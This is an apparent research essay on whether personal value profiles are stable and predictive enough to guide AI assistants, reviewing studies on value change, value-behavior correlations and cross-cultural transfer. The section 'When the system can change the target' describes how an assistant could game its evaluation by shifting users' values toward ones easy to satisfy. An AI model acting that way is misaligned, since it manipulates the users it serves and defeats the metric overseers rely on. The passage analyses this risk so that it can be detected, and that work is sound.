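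*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured values and traits in the same Australian panel twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two measurements was .75 for traits and .55 for values. The comparison favors traits, because each trait score combined four questions, while each value had a single item, which respondents compared with other items several times.

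Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, found that other people's ratings of a person's values were as stable over three years as the person's own ratings. This makes it less likely that self-ratings are stable only because people repeat a fixed story about themselves, although acquaintances can hold on to old impressions too.

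### Whether strong priorities last longer

More surprisingly, Lake and colleagues found that a value's stability depends on how important it is to the person. They showed 2,875 people 21 sets of five values and asked which value in each set was most important to them and which was least. They calculated quantile correlations, which estimate how closely the first and second scores are related around a chosen point of the distribution, such as the 80th percentile.

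At the 80th percentile, the average stability of values was .77, about the same as for traits (.74). At the 20th percentile, it was about .36. The difference was largest for power over resources, with stabilities of .92 and .25. Trait stability hardly varied across percentiles. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on the values they hold strongly, and that acting on a value strengthens it.

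Benevolence and security were exceptions to this pattern. Participants rated them the most important values overall, and Lake and colleagues suspect that social norms push people to act on these values whether or not they personally care about them.

The scoring method may partly explain why strong values appear more stable. Each score is the square root of the ratio of "most important" to "least important" choices, and runs from 0.25 to 4. A value chosen equally often as most and least important scores 1, so the scale is four times as long above that point as below it. Stretching the top of the scale in both surveys raises quantile correlations there, even if people are no more consistent about their strong values. Lake and colleagues found related patterns with ordinary ratings, which counts against this explanation, but that check didn't measure stability over time with ratings alone.

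If the finding holds up, a profile is most reliable for the values a user cares about most, and a system should be cautious about acting on low scores. For example, a low score for power two years ago is poor evidence that the user doesn't want a promotion now.

### What moves values

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after an event, an intervention or just a period of time. It reports change as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

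| What happened between surveys | Values | Hedges' g | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| War or terrorist attack | Conservation | 0.94 | 3 |
| Economic change in the region | Conservation | 0.79 | 2 |
| Deliberate intervention | Self-transcendence | 0.51 | 6 |
| Deliberate intervention | Self-enhancement | 0.50 | 3 |
| Time alone | Conservation | 0.46 | 7 |
| Time alone | Self-transcendence | 0.37 | 8 |
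| Education | Self-transcendence | 0.31 | 11 |
| Emigration | Conservation | 0.22 | 4 |

These numbers don't support strong conclusions. Time alone had a larger effect than education or emigration, so the studies can't show that going to university or moving abroad changed anyone's values. The results also varied enormously between studies. All four groups of values have positive effects, even groups that the theory places opposite each other. Pop and David looked for change in either direction, so they may have pooled the size of each change without its sign. If so, random fluctuation would count as change too, and the average would always be above zero.

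Individual studies give better evidence of how long a change lasts. Bardi and colleagues describe research by Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, who compared groups of Finnish students before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Security became more important to students and then returned to its earlier level. Lönnqvist and colleagues described a similar rebound among Ingrian-Finnish migrants two years after they moved. A profile taken just after a shock could therefore be less accurate a few years later than the one it replaced.

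Personal upheavals matter too. In another study, Bardi and colleagues had 135 Australian adults report their life events over two years. Each event carried points, such as 20 for a change of school and 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points had changed their values more (*r* = .25), and points predicted this change somewhat better than age did. But they barely predicted which values would change. Only tradition clearly changed more in people with more points, rising for some and falling for others. An assistant that learns of a user's divorce therefore has reason to ask about their values again, but it can't infer from the divorce what those values are now.

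### How soon a profile goes out of date

For most adults over 30, noise in the first questionnaire is a bigger problem than the age of the scores. The Dutch figures suggest that a profile loses little accuracy between one and twelve years after it is measured, but that it wasn't very accurate to begin with. Averaging scores from repeated questionnaires therefore helps more than replacing old scores with new ones. If single scores correlate at .53 over a year, the standard formula for combining measurements puts the reliability of an average of two at about .69, and of four at about .82. The priorities of teenagers and people in their early twenties actually change, so their old answers should count for less.

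Adults' values are mostly stable, but only in the sense that their broad priorities last for years. A single questionnaire is still not a precise record of one person's values. A developer could reasonably keep every set of answers with its date, give recent ones somewhat more weight, and ask again after a major life event.

### When the system can change the target

All of this assumes that the user's values change for reasons unrelated to the system. An assistant that someone consults every day about work, money and family might influence them. Suppose a user cares more about independence than security, and an assistant keeps pointing out risks. A year later, the user's scores have reversed. If the developer judges the assistant by how well its advice matches the user's current scores, the assistant now does well because it changed the user's values, without having changed its advice. Training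 on that measure could reward the system for moving people toward values that are easy to satisfy. Rewards inferred from choices have the same weakness, since a system can influence choices too.

Such influence would be hard to detect in any one person's questionnaire scores. With a one-year correlation of .53, individual scores typically move by almost a full standard deviation in a year. A push of half a standard deviation, about what Pop and David found for deliberate interventions, would be hard to distinguish from this ordinary movement. It would be obvious in the average of 1,000 users, where random movement leaves an uncertainty of about 0.03 standard deviations. To detect it, developers would have to compare users' average scores with those of similar people who don't use the system. If a system made every user slightly more cautious, the rank order would stay the same, as it did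 after the war in the table of three people, and the scores would look stable.

Even when the influence is detected, designers still have to choose which value profile the system should follow. Keeping the original profile removes the incentive to change people's values, but it also holds a new parent to the priorities they had as a student. Following the latest profile respects real change but also accepts changes caused by manipulation. Showing users both profiles and letting them choose seems better than either option, but people whose values have shifted will tend to approve of the shift, even if manipulation caused it.

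Asking people about their values can also change them. Rokeach developed a successful method for changing values by making people notice inconsistencies in their own priorities. An assistant that tells users their latest answers conflict with their earlier ones would be doing something similar. Developers could at least keep the profile from before the user started using the system, and require a good reason for any large departure from it. How good the reason must be depends on what people are owed, which can't be determined by making questionnaires more accurate.

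## How strongly values correlate with behavior

Stable scores are of little use as a target unless people who score differently also act differently. Psychologists usually test this with value-expressive behaviors, which they choose in advance because each appears to serve one particular value, as keeping religious holidays might serve tradition. They then correlate the importance people give a value with how often those people act in these ways.

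### Matching behaviors to values

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, ran three studies of common behaviors that people repeat often. They wanted to know whether all ten broad values relate to behavior, and they found large differences:

| Relation to the matching behaviors | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
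| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

The behaviors also had a structure much like the circle of values, as the theory predicts.

Lake and colleagues' Australian respondents rated benevolence and security as the most important values overall, but these values are in the bottom row of the table, among the poorest predictors of behavior. A personal assistant would therefore have trouble predicting what a typical person does from the values that person ranks highest. Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms partly hide the influence of these values on behavior.

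The four-country study by Schwartz, Cieciuch and others also measured how values correlate with behavior, using the 19 narrower values. It covered 1,857 people and 85 behaviors, with ratings from both the people themselves and their partners. For eight of the values, the correlation with the matching behaviors ranged from .31 to .48.

Noise in the behavior ratings lowers the measured correlations between values and behavior. People's ratings of their own behavior correlated at only .43 with their partners' ratings. If the errors in the two ratings are independent and about equally large, even a value that completely determined behavior would correlate at only √.43, or about .66, with one person's rating of that behavior. Correlations of .31 to .48 look respectable compared with that maximum.

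On the other hand, people who report both their values and their behavior can adjust their answers so that the two match. In a pilot for the four-country study, correlations were higher when participants reported their behavior first. Someone who has just reported taking a lot of risks may rate excitement as more important to be consistent. The order of the questions can't change how people have behaved, so part of the correlation must come from answering the questionnaire.

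The wording of the behavior items can also inflate the correlations. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, object to items like doing "risky things for the thrill of it", which Schwartz and Butenko used in 2014 as a behavior that expresses stimulation. The item includes the motive, so a woman who thinks of herself as a thrill-seeker will agree with it, and will also say that the portrait of an adventurous person is like her, whatever she did last month. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, similarly argue that if the behavior questions are abstract enough, researchers may only be correlating two parts of a person's self-image. They think that even the weak to moderate correlations in this literature may be too high.

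### Meta-analyses

No meta-analysis appears to cover all of Schwartz's values across a wide range of behaviors. The existing ones each cover a single value, a single area of behavior, or a concept related to values.

The clearest figures are for materialism, the importance people give to acquiring money and possessions that show status. Materialism is near power and achievement on the circle and opposite universalism, which includes care for nature, so the theory predicts that materialists will do less for the environment. Hurst, Dittmar and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between materialistic values and environmental attitudes and behaviors*, combined nine samples with 2,667 people and found an average correlation of −.24 between materialism and environmental behavior (95 percent confidence interval −.30 to −.17). All nine correlations were negative, between −.11 and −.37. The weakest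 came from a study that asked students about their environmental goals, which are closer to intentions than to behavior.

All nine studies measured materialism and behavior at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Seven samples were American, one British and one Chilean. The relation was stronger in samples from the general population than among students, which is mildly encouraging because psychologists rely heavily on students.

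Hurst and colleagues analyzed environmental attitudes separately from behavior. Across eight samples, materialism's average correlation with attitudes was −.22, almost the same as for behavior, but the individual correlations ranged from −.56 to +.09. The one positive correlation came from the Chilean sample, where materialists held slightly greener attitudes than other people but behaved less greenly (*r* = −.33). Using attitudes as a stand-in for behavior would have given the wrong direction in that sample. Hurst and colleagues found no significant difference between the average correlations for attitudes and behavior, although a common model, in which values shape attitudes and attitudes then shape behavior, implies that values should correlate more strongly with attitudes.

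The largest meta-analysis in this area, *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016), combined 111 studies of moral identity rather than values strictly speaking. Moral identity is roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Its average correlation with moral behavior was .22 (confidence interval .19 to .25). The interval is for the average, so individual studies can fall well outside it. The correlation was about the same for helping others, avoiding antisocial behavior and ethical behavior. It was higher in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, as we would expect if people adjust their answers to be consistent.

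Research on prosocial and antisocial behavior has focused more on which values matter than on how much. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* is a meta-analysis of what motivates each kind of behavior, based on how it correlates with different values. In *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, Joyal-Desmarais (2024) used four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. Values focused on other people went with more prosocial and less antisocial outcomes, and this was highly consistent across countries. Values focused on oneself tended to go with more of both, though the link with prosocial outcomes varied a lot between countries. A system that inferred from a user's ambition that they don't give to charity would often be wrong. But the outcomes included attitudes as well as behavior, so the links may be less consistent across countries for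 behavior alone.

The evidence that moral values predict behavior is weaker still. Van den Berg and colleagues looked at earlier studies relating general moral values to specific behaviors and found that the significant correlations were no higher than .2 to .3. In three studies of their own, they used two questionnaires, one measuring the moral foundations and the other measuring seven values related to cooperation, such as reciprocity and respect for property. Both were poor predictors of everyday behavior such as volunteering and following COVID-19 rules, even though the respondents reported the behavior themselves. Moral values that the researchers tailored to each behavior predicted it somewhat better.

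Some meta-analyses compare values with personality traits and contain no data on behavior. *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, by Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, combined 60 studies of how Schwartz's values relate to the Big Five traits: openness to experience, agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. PsyPost's *Dark triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness to change values* describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Nikolay Petrov and colleagues of how values relate to the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Even a strong correlation between valuing power and being manipulative would not show how often people who value power manipulate anyone.

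### A whole profile at once

An AI system that has a person's value profile can use all the scores together, which should predict behavior better than any single score. Hanel and colleagues tested this with 236 of their Cardiff students, 212 of them women. All 19 values together explained 14 percent of the variance in self-reported helping and 23 percent in self-reported environmental behavior, after adjustment for the number of predictors.

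The importance people placed on protecting nature, measured with three questions, explained 23 percent of the variance in environmental behavior by itself, and the other 18 values added almost nothing. For helping, the best single value explained only about 8 percent, and the full profile explained more.

Protecting nature was again the value that best predicted helping (*r* = .29). Benevolence, or caring for people one is close to, correlated with helping at .17, hardly more than wanting control over other people (.16). The scoring may explain some of this. Hanel and colleagues averaged the ratings for each value and don't mention centering them on each person's mean. Without centering, people who give high ratings to everything will seem both to hold every value and to help a lot. The helping scale also asked about acts such as giving a stranger a lift, while benevolence in Schwartz's theory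 concerns family and friends. Still, a developer going by the values' names would have expected benevolence to be the best predictor.

The 14 and 23 percent figures also apply only if the researchers know the ideal weight for each value. In practice they have to estimate 19 weights from 236 students, and those weights will fit other people less well. Using Browne's formula, a standard way to estimate this loss, we can expect the weights to explain about 9 percent of the variance in helping and 18 percent in environmental behavior among new students from the same population.

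### Votes, donations and games

Outcomes that people can't easily distort to match their self-image would provide better evidence, and votes are a good candidate. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen used the European Social Survey, in which 20,464 voters in 20 countries completed the 21-item values questionnaire and named the party they had voted for. Political scientists had separately rated each party's positions from 0 to 10. Respondents could misreport their vote, but they could not influence the experts' ratings.

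The ten values together explained 8 percent of the variance in the party's position on cultural issues, such as immigration and same-sex marriage. They explained 4 percent for economic policy and 1 percent for how much the party campaigned against elites. These figures exclude what age and gender explain. Universalism was the most useful predictor, and people who rated it highly voted for parties that were more liberal on culture and more left-wing on economics.

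Education made a big difference:

| Party's position on | College graduates | Other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural issues | 13% | 5% |
| Economic policy | 10% | 3% |
| Opposition to elites | 1% | 1% |

Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen suggest that graduates know more about what the parties stand for, so they can more easily match their vote to their values. A developer who tested a value profile mainly on graduates would therefore overestimate how well it works for everyone else.

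The direction of the relation between a value and behavior can also differ by region. People who valued tradition tended to vote for economically right-wing parties in Western Europe but for economically left-wing ones in post-communist countries, perhaps because the past they want to preserve there included a larger welfare state. A better questionnaire would not fix this, because a rule that predicted economic votes from tradition in Warsaw or Paris could fail in the other city even if a tradition score of 5 meant exactly the same thing in both.

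Voting for a party may also change a person's values. Someone who picks a party because they like its leader may come to share the party's outlook. This would weaken the claim that values guide what people do, though value scores would still predict votes just as well.

Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen found the result of 8 percent surprisingly high. They compared it with a 2019 study in which Skimina and colleagues correlated values with reports of more than 200 behaviors, including hobbies, social life and managing money. Only religious behaviors such as praying were as strongly related to values as votes were. For an AI system, this comparison matters more than results for behaviors chosen to match a value, because those behaviors leave out most of what people do in a day, and users will ask for help with all of it.

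Evidence on money is more limited. Hurst and colleagues include Richins and Dawson's 1992 survey of 205 Americans, in which more materialistic people gave less to environmental organizations (*r* = −.21). But the survey measured giving with a single question rather than donation records.

Their meta-analysis also includes two experiments by Sheldon and McGregor with a resource game, in which each player does better by taking more from a common pool, but the whole group ends up worse off if everyone does so. More materialistic students took more, with correlations equivalent to −.32 among 80 students and −.17 among 152. The average weighted by sample size is −.22, close to the −.24 for all nine samples. So the link between materialism and behavior doesn't seem to depend entirely on self-reports. But the samples are small, and the −.32 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.11 to −.50.

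Hanel and colleagues had students divide points between themselves and a stranger. Students who shared the points evenly gave more importance to justice and equality for all (*r* = .24) and less to wealth (−.17). Sharing evenly was almost unrelated to how much they valued caring for people close to them (.06). The theory predicts this difference between the values, since the other person was a stranger. But sharing in this task was unrelated to how often students said they helped people in daily life (.02). If two measures of generosity can be unrelated, no value score can predict both well.

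### What a correlation means for one person

The share of variance explained is hard to translate into decisions about one user. A more concrete question is how often a value score places someone in the correct half, that is, how often people who are above the median on the value are also above the median on the behavior, and people below it are below. If both measures follow bell curves, the answer is

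share in the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

To see why, we can treat the behavior score as a mixture of the value score and an unrelated influence, such as luck. On a graph with the value on one axis and luck on the other, people form a round cloud, so the share of people in any slice from the center depends only on its angle. One line through the center divides high from low values, and another divides high from low behavior. Values predict behavior correctly for people who are high on both or low on both, and these people occupy two opposite slices between the lines. With no correlation, the lines cross at a right angle, so each slice is 90 degrees and the two together hold 50 percent of people. A correlation of .30 tilts the behavior line by arcsin(.30), about 17.5 degrees, which widens each slice to 107.5 degrees. Together they then cover 215 of the 360 degrees, or about 60 percent.

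If a value correlates at .30 with a behavior, it can be used to predict whether a person is in the upper or lower half on that behavior with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The earlier comparisons of two people picked at random use the same formula.

Here are the main results in these terms. All correlations are shown without their signs. Where several values predict an outcome together, the correlation is the square root of the proportion of variance they explain.

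| Predictor and outcome | Correlation | Variance explained | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values and voting for an anti-elite party | .10 | 1% | 53% |
| Moral identity and moral behavior | .22 | 5% | 57% |
| Materialism and environmental behavior | .24 | 6% | 58% |
| Ten values and a party's cultural position | .28 | 8% | 59% |
| The same, college graduates only | .36 | 13% | 62% |
| Eight narrow values and their matching behaviors | .31 to .48 | 10% to 23% | 60% to 66% |
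| 19 values and self-reported helping | .37 | 14% | 62% |
| 19 values and self-reported environmental behavior | .48 | 23% | 66% |

Dividing people into halves is crude, and an assistant may care more about users with extreme scores. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, uses thirds instead. At a correlation of .25, someone in the top third on the predictor has a 44 percent chance of being in the top third on the outcome and a 24 percent chance of being in the bottom third. Guessing would give 33 percent for each. Someone in the middle third on the predictor has a 34 percent chance of being in the middle third on the outcome, so a middle score has almost no predictive value. A third of users have such a score on any given value.

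Small correlations can still be useful for large groups. Mõttus gives the example of conscientiousness and physical health, which correlate at only about .05. If that link were causal, a program that raised conscientiousness from low to medium in 100,000 people could move nearly 2,000 of them out of poor health. Similarly, a company that chooses default settings for millions of users could benefit from knowing their average values. But averaging over people doesn't help an assistant that advises one person.

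The correlations in the table also overstate how well values predict single decisions, because most of them describe behavior averaged over many acts. Hanel and colleagues' helping scale has 20 items, such as giving money to charity. Its alpha of .84 implies that the items correlate with each other at about .21 on average. If the items vary about equally, the .29 correlation between protecting nature and the whole scale corresponds to about .14 for a typical item. A correlation of .14 correctly predicts whether a person is in the upper or lower half on that item 55 percent of the time. For the 12 environmental items, the same calculation reduces the correlation from .48 to about .23, which gives a correct prediction 57 percent of the time.

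Each item still asks about a habit, so the correlation with what someone does on a particular occasion is probably even lower. An assistant that handles many similar choices for a user would do better overall than these figures suggest, because good and bad guesses partly cancel out, but this doesn't help with a single decision, such as whether to leave a job.

### What the correction for noise does and doesn't justify

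Hurst and colleagues also corrected their correlations for unreliable measures, with the same formula as in the earlier Cardiff example. In the Chilean sample, the materialism scale had a reliability of .82 and the behavior scale .57, so

−.33 / √(.82 × .57) = −.48

Across all nine samples, the average correlation strengthened from −.24 to −.32. Correcting the Chilean correlation only for noise in the behavior scale gives −.44, which is the fairer figure for an AI system.

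Even this partial correction assumes that the noise is irrelevant to the user. That is reasonable if the assistant needs to know how environmentally friendly someone's life is in general, since a clumsy scale is a flaw in the research, but not if the assistant has to predict a single act. When people who care about nature drive to work because it's raining, a psychologist can treat the drive as noise around their general tendency, but an assistant planning the commute has to predict the drive.

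The correction is also valid only if the errors in the two measures are independent. If people slant their answers about values and behavior in the same direction, part of the observed correlation is an artifact, and dividing by a number below 1 makes the artifact larger. Overlapping wording in the two measures creates the same problem. The most extreme result in the meta-analysis, which concerns attitudes, is the correlation between materialism and a scale on the importance of consuming less. It goes from −.56 to −.87 after correction, but using both scales is close to asking the same question in reverse.

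Some of the reliabilities are also assumed. For the single question about donations, Hurst and colleagues used .57, a figure from research on one-item measures of job satisfaction. That assumption accounts for much of the correlation's change from −.21 to −.31.

### Comparison with personality traits

Values predict behavior fairly well by the standards of psychology. Mõttus notes that correlations much above .30 are rare in the field. One of the best-known findings about personality, that conscientious people do better at work, rests on a correlation of about .25 with supervisors' ratings. Since someone other than the employee rates the performance, the fairest comparison is with the votes, where ten values together reached about .28. On this rough comparison, values and traits predict behavior about equally well, though the voting result needs ten value scores and the conscientiousness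 result only one trait score.

Traits have a built-in advantage over values in predicting behavior. As Parks-Leduc and colleagues point out, a person who never did anything creative would not count as creative, but someone can value creativity without ever acting on it. Predicting behavior from a trait is therefore partly predicting it from earlier behavior, so it's somewhat impressive that values predict nearly as well. This supports the idea that values help explain what people do, but it gives a developer no reason to prefer them, because the developer can use whichever measure predicts best.

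Self-ratings also seem to match observers' ratings more closely for traits than for value-expressive behavior. People's ratings of their own traits correlate at about .50 with ratings by someone who knows them well, compared with .43 for the behaviors in the four-country study. The difference is small, and the studies used different people and questions.

More specific measures tend to predict behavior better than traits or values do. *Big Five and HEXACO Personality* (Soutter, 2020) cites the first meta-analysis of environmental behavior (Hines et al., 1987). After corrections, environmental attitudes correlated at .35 with the behavior, about the same as materialism does in Hurst and colleagues' corrected figures. People's stated commitment to act correlated at .49. An assistant trying to predict whether a user will take the train will probably learn more by asking if they plan to than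 by asking about their views on nature.

The averages may also hide large differences between people. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues accept that the relations between values and behavior are usually weak to moderate, but propose that a value is more strongly related to behavior among people who consider it important.

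## When values carry over to new situations

Poole and Jahanbakhsh favor values over records of past choices because values should apply in situations that nobody has recorded. Such a situation may be a new occasion, as when a man who recycles at home finishes another bottle. It may involve a new domain, as when he picks a pension fund for the first time and has to decide whether to avoid oil companies. Or it may involve a new culture, as when a developer learns how people who value nature behave in Germany and applies the same rule in Brazil. Most correlations between values and behavior concern familiar habits, so they are mainly relevant to new occasions.

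Even in familiar situations, values predict single acts poorly. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* (2018) describes the link between values and behavior as weak or even nonexistent when the behavior isn't self-reported. "Nonexistent" is too strong, since materialistic students took more in the resource games. But psychologists agree that there is a gap between values and behavior, and they have proposed several causes. A developer could work around some of these but not others.

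### Averages and single acts

Every act has causes other than values, such as the weather or a late bus. If these causes vary from one act to the next, they partly cancel out when researchers average many acts, while the influence of the value remains. Suppose each act correlates with the value at *r*, and any two acts correlate with each other at ρ. The correlation between the value and the average of *k* acts is then

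*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

To derive this, we scale every measure to a variance of 1 and add up the acts. The sum's covariance with the value is *kr*. The sum's variance is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ, because it contains *k* variances of 1 and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρ. Dividing *kr* by the square root of that variance gives the formula.

With *r* = .15 and ρ = .20, the average of ten acts correlates with the value at .15 × √10 / √2.8, or about .28:

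| Acts averaged | Correlation with the value | Correct half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 | 55% |
| 10 | .28 | 59% |
| 50 | .32 | 60% |
| No limit | .34 | 61% |

The gains soon level off because the acts share other causes, such as habit or income, which averaging doesn't remove. If the value were their only shared cause, the acts would correlate with each other at only .15², or about .02.

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) explains the same pattern in psychological terms. It distinguishes a value trait, which is how important a value is to someone in general, from a value state, which is how important it is to them during a particular act. A woman who prizes benevolence is more sensitive than other people to situations that call for it, so the trait becomes visible over many occasions, even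 though she doesn't act benevolently all the time.

Aggregation explains much of the gap, but an assistant often has to advise on a single act. A more reliable values questionnaire would raise *r* a little for single acts, but each act would still have other causes.

### Social norms

Bardi and Schwartz proposed that norms weaken the link between values and behavior. If everyone in an office signs a colleague's birthday card because it would be rude not to, nobody can tell from the signatures who is benevolent. This would explain why benevolence and conformity predicted behavior poorly in their studies while stimulation predicted it well, since few norms require people to seek excitement.

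The proposal implies that the stronger the norm for a behavior, the weaker its correlation with the matching value. Schwartz and Butenko could not confirm this pattern in Russia, nor could Schwartz, Cieciuch and others in their later four-country study. Norms may still influence what people do, but they don't seem to explain why some behaviors reflect values better than others.

A related idea about differences between countries has more support. Psychologists call a culture tight if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if the opposite is true. *When guiding principles do not guide* (Elster and Gelfand, 2021) analyzed World Values Survey data from 38,924 people in 24 nations and found that self-transcendence was more weakly related to civic involvement and environmental behavior in tighter cultures.

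Tight and loose countries differ in many other ways, so it helps to test the effect of tightness experimentally. In *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values* (2026), Elster and Ron induced either personal values or social norms and measured the effect on environmental behavior. They measured how tight people's culture was in one study (762 people) and manipulated tightness in another (564 people). As they predicted, only personal values affected behavior in loose contexts, though not all their other predictions held. It seems reasonable for an assistant to rely less on a value profile where norms are strict, but nobody has worked out by how much.

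### Strongly held values

An ordinary correlation describes a whole sample with one number, so it can't show whether a value is more closely tied to behavior among people who care about it more. Lee and colleagues tested this with quantile correlations, which Lake and colleagues also used to study stability. The method builds on quantile regression. An ordinary regression line follows the average of one measure as the other rises, while a quantile regression line follows a chosen percentile, such as the 20th or 80th. If the lines for different percentiles have different slopes, the relation is stronger in one part of the distribution than in another.

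In a large and varied sample, Lee and colleagues found that values were more strongly related to behavior at high levels of importance than at low levels. For example, a developer would learn more about behavior from the difference between valuing tradition a lot and valuing it enormously than from the difference between caring about it slightly and not at all. The pattern held both for behaviors chosen to express values and for behaviors that circumstances strongly constrain, such as the share of spending that goes to clothing and shoes, though people reported all of this behavior themselves.

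Noise could produce some of this pattern. Lake and colleagues found a stability of .77 for strong values and .36 for weak ones. If noise caused that whole gap, a value that was equally related to behavior in everyone might show a correlation of .30 among people who hold it strongly and .30 × √(.36/.77), or about .21, among people who hold it weakly.

### What people think an act is for

Two people with the same values can act differently because they disagree about which act serves those values. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, give the example of electric cars. Someone who cares about nature will want one if they think it helps the environment, and will dislike it if they think it does more harm than a petrol car. Ponizovskiy and colleagues call such a judgment a value-instantiating belief. It links one act to one value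 and can vary in strength and direction.

They tested this online with 1,724 people, mostly Americans, who completed the 57-item values questionnaire and then read about three invented choices. Each choice came in three versions, which the researchers assigned at random. One version described the act as serving a value, another as going against that value, and a neutral version did neither. For example, the neutral version of the first choice described an immigrant who was well qualified for an IT job. The favorable version added that he had faced discrimination, and the unfavorable version added that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment.

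This table shows how much people's intention to act, on a seven-point scale, changed with each extra point on the value:

| Choice | Value | Serves the value | Neutral | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the immigrant | Equality and justice for all | +0.52 | +0.32 | −0.39 |
| Share a ride with a stranger | Personal security | +0.03 | −0.70 | −0.56 |
| Take a training course | Following rules | +0.20 | +0.21 | −0.13 |

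Changing the description could reverse the relation. People who cared more about equality were keener to hire the applicant in the first version and less keen in the last. Of these nine figures, only the +0.03 didn't differ significantly from zero, although security-minded people did have a somewhat more favorable attitude to the ride when reviewers called the driver careful.

These results don't fully isolate beliefs, because a harassment accusation is a new fact about the applicant. Employers could reasonably regard the two versions as different choices. The researchers also measured attitudes and intentions, not actions.

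Still, the neutral versions are fairly good evidence for transfer. Participants had never before decided whether to hire this man or ride with this driver, yet their values were related to their intentions in all three cases. They seem to have filled in the missing beliefs themselves. Security-minded people rejected the ride even when the description didn't mention safety, presumably because they already thought rides with strangers were dangerous. A system could use values in the same way if it knew the user's relevant beliefs, but a value profile doesn't contain them.

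Beliefs about what serves a value also differ between countries. In work that Ponizovskiy and colleagues summarize, Hanel and colleagues found that saving water was a typical example of environmentalism in Brazil but not in the United Kingdom, and that the reverse was true of choosing greener transport. They expect values to predict typical examples, which psychologists call value instantiations, better than unusual ones. An assistant that had learned about environmentalism from British users might therefore pay too much attention to a Brazilian user's transport choices and too little to their water use.

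In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), Maio, Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of typical examples in four experiments. Participants thought about equality in a typical case, such as discrimination against women, or in an unusual one, such as discrimination against left-handed people. They then divided points between members of arbitrary groups. Those who had considered a typical case shared more equally than those who had considered an unusual case or had only been reminded of equality in general. According to Ponizovskiy and colleagues, participants thought both kinds of discrimination were equally unfair. So people may apply a value less readily when the example is unfamiliar, even if they agree that the act violates the value. This matters for alignment because those who defend values as a target most need them to work in unfamiliar cases.

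### Values in the moment

Skimina and colleagues asked 374 Polish people, mostly young women, to install an app that prompted them seven times a day for a week. At each prompt, people wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether they had chosen to do it. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how important each of nine values had been to them during the activity.

Participants reported 13,873 acts and described 31 percent of them as imposed by other people or by circumstances. The researchers left these out because they assumed such acts don't reflect people's true values. That makes sense for studying values, but a system that predicts what someone will do next has to account for imposed acts too.

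After some unusable answers were removed, the study had 9,416 voluntary acts. Those during which people rated a value as unusually important were grouped into categories, 17 of which were common enough to compare. People linked acts in 14 of these categories to at least two values. For instance, they linked exercise to achievement on some occasions and to pleasure or safety on others. Only a few activities had one dominant value, such as watching television, where pleasure made up 49 percent of the links. People sometimes linked the same activity to values on opposite sides of the circle, such as sleep to both pleasure and security.

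The researchers' wording caused some odd results. They described power over resources as "gain some advantage for yourself", and participants linked that phrase most often to sleeping, resting and eating, probably because they read it as anything that was good for them.

The study shows what people thought their activities were for, but not whether general values predict those activities. Participants rated the values during the activities, and this analysis did not compare the ratings with an earlier values questionnaire. The main lesson for an assistant is that it could correctly predict that someone will go running and still not know what they want from the run. If they run for pleasure, a strict training plan could be bad advice.

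### Whether values come before behavior

Whether values cause behavior or behavior causes values matters more in new situations than in familiar ones. Suppose a man has cycled to work for years and has come to see himself as caring about nature as a result. His score for valuing nature will predict that he cycles tomorrow, even if caring about nature never influenced what he did. But it may not predict how he votes on a new wind farm, because the score only reflects a habit that has nothing to do with wind farms. Values carry over only if they influence the new behavior or share causes with it.

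Researchers can study whether values carry over to new situations by measuring values first and behavior later. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (Scholz-Kuhn, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,184 Swiss children from about age seven. The children reported their values four times, three to four months apart. Their teachers rated their behavior, so the children couldn't adjust the ratings to match their own answers about values.

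Children's values predicted their behavior at the next measurement, except that conservation values did not predict disciplined behavior. Behavior also predicted later values in every case. For example, more supportive children later gave more importance to self-transcendence, and more disciplined children gave more importance to conservation. Values and behavior therefore seem to influence each other, although other causes, such as encouragement from parents, could contribute to both.

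However, average self-transcendence values rose substantially over the study and average self-enhancement values fell, while the average levels of the matching behaviors changed relatively little. A group's values can apparently change without much visible change in what its members do.

Starting a business is a harder test, since most people have no habit of doing it. *The effect of personal values on both entrepreneurial intentions and new venture* (2025) treats it as a process and examines how values relate to both the intention to start a business and the creation of one. Values could affect what people plan without affecting what they carry out. Another team, using data on 593 people from 2010 and 2019, reported that conservation and self-transcendence led people into self-employment through their intention to start a business. A developer relying on the values' names would probably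 have guessed self-direction or stimulation.

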